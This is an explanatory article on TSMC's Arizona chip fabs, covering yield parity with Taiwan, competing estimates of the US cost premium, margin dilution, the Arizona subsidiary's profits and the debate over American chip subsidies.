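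On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, with President Trump present. Wei mentioned an additional $100 billion at the ceremony, and Trump put the total at $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported the $100 billion as new money. Within hours, TSMC told Reuters that Wei had been referring to its July announcement and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Faisal, though a White House official stood by the $365 billion figure. TSMC gave no production date for the fifth fab.

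The expansion is weak evidence that Arizona's yield matched Taiwan's. It makes a serious hidden failure at the first fab less likely, because TSMC would have been reluctant to quadruple its commitment after one. But Wei attributed the growth to demand for AI chips and support from American customers and governments, which would both have pushed TSMC to expand even if Arizona's yield had stayed a few points below Taiwan's.

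## What equal yields did and did not settle about cost

In April 2022, Morris Chang called American chipmaking futile on a podcast from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He blamed both a lack of manufacturing talent and high costs, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Later arguments about Arizona often treated these as one problem, but a fab can make chips well and still make them too expensively to compete. Yield directly reflects how well a fab works, but it is only one factor in what its chips cost.

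TSMC's statements since January 2025 remove most of the doubt about quality, at least for N4. They are better evidence about an American site than about American workers, because about half of the staff in mid-2024 had come from Taiwan.

### How much a better yield saves

The link between yield and cost is a simple division:

cost per good chip = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Suppose a wafer in Taiwan costs $15,000 and yields 80% of its 500 dies, as in the earlier example, so each good chip costs $37.50. With a yield of 84%, Arizona would get 420 good chips per wafer instead of 400, so it could spend 5% more on each wafer, or $15,750, and still match Taiwan's cost per chip. These yields are illustrative, since TSMC has never disclosed the real ones.

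| Extra cost of a wafer in Arizona | Cost per good chip, Arizona yield 80% | Cost per good chip, Arizona yield 84% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $37.50 | $35.71 |
| 5% | $39.38 | $37.50 |
| 10% | $41.25 | $39.29 |
| 50% | $56.25 | $53.57 |
| 100% | $75.00 | $71.43 |

The value of 4 percentage points depends on the starting yield. A rise from 45% to 49%, which is plausible for a very large die, would offset a wafer premium of almost 9%, while a rise from 95% to 99% would offset about 4%. If Taiwan's yield is 80%, even a perfect yield in Arizona would offset a premium of only 25%, so it could not make up for wafers that cost 50% more.

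A poor yield could have raised costs much more. If only 60% of Arizona's dies had worked, against 80% in Taiwan, each good chip would have cost a third more even at the same wafer price. Equal yields ruled out that extra cost, but the cost of the wafer was still in dispute.

### What the estimates of the premium measure

Chang's 50% figure originally described a different factory, TSMC's older American fab in Washington State. In the Brookings podcast, he said TSMC had been "extremely naive" to expect that fab to cost about as much as its Taiwanese ones, and that it cost about 50% more. PC Gamer's *TSMC founder Morris Chang believes US based chip production will be an* quotes the passage but wrongly places the fab in Oregon, just across the state line.

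SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* reports that TSMC took four years to get that fab running normally, and that the fab's profit margin on identical products stayed 20–25% below Taiwan's. If that gap is in percentage points and Taiwan's margin was 50%, the American fab's costs were 40% to 50% higher at the same selling price, which is close to what Chang said. The fab was still operating in 2022, so it is a precedent for a working plant whose costs stay high.

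Chang repeated the figure in November 2022, at a press conference after an Asia-Pacific summit. Asked about the cost of setting up plants in the United States, he said costs there were at least 50% higher "according to experience", as summarized by Taiwan's Office of the President. TechNode's *TSMC sends engineers to US plant* (2022) took him to mean the cost of building fabs. The difference matters because the building is only part of a wafer's cost. If the building accounted for 15% of that cost, a 50% more expensive building would raise the wafer's cost by 7.5%.

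In 2023 he went further and warned that moving chip production from Asia to the United States would double its cost. That claim covered the whole American programme rather than one site. The Macau Daily Times, which reported the warning, attributed the 50% estimate for Arizona to TSMC.

The lowest estimate came in March 2025, when Hutcheson's *TSMC'S True Cost* (TechInsights, 2025) put the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at just under 10%. Hutcheson used a model that calculates costs for individual machines and process steps. He found a gap of roughly 200% in labour costs between Taiwan and the US, but labour made up less than 2% of the total cost and equipment well over two-thirds. Even if American labour costs three times as much, it adds only about 4% to the cost of a wafer.

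A reader then objected that the same TechInsights model showed costs more than twice as high in Arizona. Hutcheson (2025) replied in *The Chip Insider®* that he had compared two hypothetical fabs of equal capacity, built at the same time with the same equipment. This comparison left out the advantage of the real Fab 18 in Tainan, where TSMC had already depreciated much of the fab's early cost.

Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads the price of a machine over several years. After that, the machine keeps working but adds no further charge. If equipment accounts for $10,000 of the cost of a $15,000 wafer in a new Taiwanese fab, the same wafer would cost about $8,300 once the charges on two-thirds of the machines have ended. That is roughly half of what it would cost in a new Arizona fab with Hutcheson's 10% premium, so the two results from his firm's model are compatible.

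Lisa Su of AMD, a TSMC customer, said in July 2025 that AMD's chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more than similar chips from Taiwan.

| Date | Who | Premium | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Chang | About 50% | Cost of TSMC's older fab in Washington State |
| November 2022 | Chang | At least 50% | Unclear: building a fab or running it |
| 2023 | Chang | 100% | Cost of chips if production moves from Asia to the United States |
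| March 2025 | TechInsights | Under 10% | Wafer cost in two identical new fabs |
| April 2025 | A reader, using TechInsights' model | Over 100% | Wafer cost in Arizona against a partly depreciated fab |
| July 2025 | Su | 5% to 20% | Cost to AMD as a customer |

The relevant wafer comparison depends on whether TSMC's older Taiwanese fabs have room for an order. If they do, sending the order to Arizona instead may double the manufacturing cost. If they are full, TSMC has to build somewhere, and the relevant comparison is between two new fabs. The second case fits 2026 better. On the July call, Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "so big" that TSMC was rushing to build in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan at once.

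The figure of under 10% is probably still too low for the first Arizona fab. It assumes two fabs of equal capacity, and TSMC has named small scale as one of its handicaps in Phoenix.

Tariffs could also raise the American cost premium. Hutcheson calculated in April 2025 that President Trump's new tariffs on imported equipment and materials would push it close to 25% if they stayed in place. His example was a High-NA EUV machine, the newest type of equipment for printing circuit patterns, whose price would rise from $500 million to $604 million. TSMC does not plan to adopt these machines until 2030, so the example does not apply directly to the first fab, but a tariff would raise the price of older tools in the same way.

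### TSMC's explanation of the gap

In January 2025, on the call where Wei first claimed parity, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked why the Arizona fab still reduced TSMC's margins when its yield was almost equal to Taiwan's. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, cited the fab's smaller scale, higher prices in the supply chain and a network of suppliers at a "very early stage", according to TSMC's *Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He later said that both fixed and variable costs were higher, but declined to break them down.

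A small fab spreads the cost of its buildings, managers and support systems over fewer wafers. It may also pay more for chemicals, spare parts and repairs if few suppliers have set up nearby. These causes do not concern the skill of the workforce. Growth could reduce all of these extra costs, though not necessarily eliminate them.

TSMC reports the effect as margin dilution, the number of percentage points by which its costlier overseas fabs lower the whole company's gross margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. The figures cover Kumamoto as well as Arizona.

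| Date of statement | TSMC's forecast of dilution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2 to 3 in each of the next five years |
| October 2025 | 1 to 2 for 2025; 2 to 3 in the early years of expansion, then 3 to 4 |
| July 2026 | 2 to 3 in the early years, then 3 to 4 |
| October 2026 | Close to 2 for 2026; 3 to 4 over the next several years |

Overseas fabs lowered TSMC's margin less in 2025 than the company had first forecast, but this does not show that Arizona had become cheap. The reduction, called dilution, is roughly the overseas fabs' share of revenue multiplied by the gap between their margin and Taiwan's. If the Taiwanese business grows quickly, the overseas share and the dilution both shrink, even if nothing changes in Arizona. On the October 2025 call, TSMC credited its "overall larger scale" for the improvement. A year later, according to 张, Huang cited scale again,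 together with cost reductions, and said that overseas costs were still higher. TSMC expected revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. Growth of that size, with no change abroad, would cut a dilution of 2.5 percentage points to about 1.7.

The forecast rise in dilution to between 3 and 4 points is equally ambiguous, because Arizona could become much more efficient while its effect on the company's margin grew. If overseas fabs bring in 5% of revenue at a margin 50 points below Taiwan's, they dilute the company's margin by 2.5 points. If they later bring in 14% at a margin only 25 points below Taiwan's, they dilute it by 3.5 points.

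Hariharan tried to work backwards from the January forecast and suggested that the overseas fabs were starting with a gross margin of only 5% or 10%. Huang would not confirm this, and Wei replied, "we are working hard to improve it." If Hariharan was right, manufacturing costs relative to price were more than twice as high abroad as in Taiwan, which is similar to what Hutcheson's reader found. But a margin that low in a fab's first months largely reflects expensive new machines and few wafers to sell, so it should improve as output grows.

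TSMC can afford the margin dilution from its overseas fabs. Its gross margin rose from 56.1% in 2024 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 despite them. On the July 2026 call, TSMC forecast that starting up its 2-nanometre process, which it runs only in Taiwan, would lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. That is a larger reduction than it expected from all its overseas fabs in 2026.

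### Who pays the premium

Customers pay part of the extra cost directly. In January 2025 an analyst asked whether wafers from Arizona would have their own price, and Wei said TSMC charged "a little bit higher" there. He said the higher costs and the value to customers of a second production site justified this, and that customers had agreed. In October 2026 he confirmed that prices still varied with location and technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

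TSMC may be spreading some of Arizona's cost across all its customers, including buyers of Taiwanese wafers. CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026), citing unnamed sources interviewed by Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC planned to raise prices by up to 10% in 2027 for both advanced and older processes, partly to cover the cost of expanding overseas.

Su's range of 5% to 20% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more it costs TSMC to manufacture in Phoenix. The cost gap could be wider if TSMC's shareholders and other customers are absorbing part of it, or narrower if TSMC charges extra because customers under political pressure to buy American will pay.

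### The Arizona subsidiary's profits

TSMC's accounts show that the subsidiary that owns the site lost NT$14.3 billion (about $450 million) in 2024, when it was paying for staff and preparation but had almost nothing to sell. It made a profit of NT$16.1 billion in 2025, although its third-quarter profit was close to zero. In the first half of 2026 it earned NT$36.1 billion (about $1.1 billion), more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

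These profits rule out the bleakest forecasts, in which Arizona would lose money for years. Arizona could still be diluting TSMC's margins, because a profitable fab can earn less on each sale than its counterparts in Taiwan. Its profits are also small compared with those of the rest of the company, which made an operating profit of about $24 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

Equal yields do not show what a wafer would cost without subsidies. If equipment accounts for two-thirds of a wafer's cost and all of it qualifies for the 25% tax credit, the credit alone is worth about 17% of the wafer's cost. That is more than the Arizona premium in TechInsights' comparison of new fabs, so a subsidized Arizona fab could look as cheap as an unsubsidized one in Taiwan.

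The timing of depreciation also affects the subsidiary's profit. Most of the second fab's equipment will not reduce profit until the fab starts production in 2027. The subsidiary will then record large new depreciation charges while output is still low. A fall in profit at that point would be normal and would not imply a poor yield.

The subsidiary's profit also depends on the prices TSMC sets, within limits imposed by tax rules, for sales between parts of the company. These prices determine which part records the profit, so outsiders who do not know the terms of the sales cannot tell how much of the subsidiary's profit comes from efficient manufacturing.

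Demand for AI chips may be the largest distortion in the subsidiary's profits. TSMC's gross margin is 67.7%, so it spends about $32 to make a product it sells for $100. If the same product cost twice as much to make in Arizona and sold at the same price, the gross margin would still be about 35%. The subsidiary's profits may therefore come more from the shortage of advanced chips, and TSMC's dominance in making them, than from low costs in Phoenix.

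### The argument over subsidies

For supporters of American chip subsidies, the yield reports made Arizona's problems look temporary. Until then, the delays and the friction between managers and engineers could be read as signs of a lasting national weakness. If the fab works as well as its Taiwanese counterparts, the remaining handicaps are mostly those that Huang listed, and they should shrink as the site grows and suppliers move in. Hutcheson's analysis supports this view, since the machines that dominate the cost of a wafer are the same in both places. He also asked why so many companies had fabs in the United States if making chips there was so expensive, and argued that "value is decisive" in such investments.

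The premium also looks smaller next to the cost of the finished product. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, about half of it for memory. At $15,000 a wafer and a yield of 45%, the B200's two large dies would account for roughly $1,000 of the total. A 10% wafer premium would add about $100, or less than 2% of the production cost, and a 50% premium would add about 8%. A buyer worried about a blockade of Taiwan might accept either increase.

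Sceptics can accept the yield reports and still reject this conclusion. Chang had told Brookings that tens of billions of dollars in subsidies were "not going to be enough", citing a working American fab whose costs had never fallen to Taiwanese levels. TSMC's own statements also support the sceptics. In January 2025, Wei said overseas fabs cost more "for everyone", and he listed the "necessary level of government support" among the conditions for building them. On that reading, the Arizona factory shows that the United States can buy advanced chipmaking, but not that the industry would stay without subsidies.

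Supporters can answer that the Washington State fab is a poor precedent because it is small and makes older chips, while TSMC plans a cluster of large, highly automated fabs in Phoenix. They can also treat the subsidy as insurance. The $6.6 billion in grants and the tax credit of about $8 billion equal about 6% of the estimated $240 billion that the pandemic chip shortages cost the American economy. If the site prevented even that fraction of a similar loss, it would repay the public money.

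But the factory provides little insurance so far. Apple's Arizona chips need only 1% to 2% as many wafers as TSMC shipped in 2024, and every new process still begins in Taiwan. Chang made a narrower case for the factory in November 2022, when he said that high costs were no reason for TSMC to stay away, because it was moving only a small share of its capacity and the United States badly needed those chips. He objected to the larger ambition of bringing the chip industry back to the United States, and one fab with a good yield does not refute that objection.

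The sceptics' best remaining argument is about the next downturn. Hutcheson said one of the industry's oldest rules is that a new fab should never compete against a depreciated one. Arizona hardly has to compete while every fab is full. If demand for AI chips fell and Taiwan's older fabs had spare capacity, customers would have to decide whether to keep paying extra for American wafers, and TSMC would have to decide whether to keep filling its most expensive lines.
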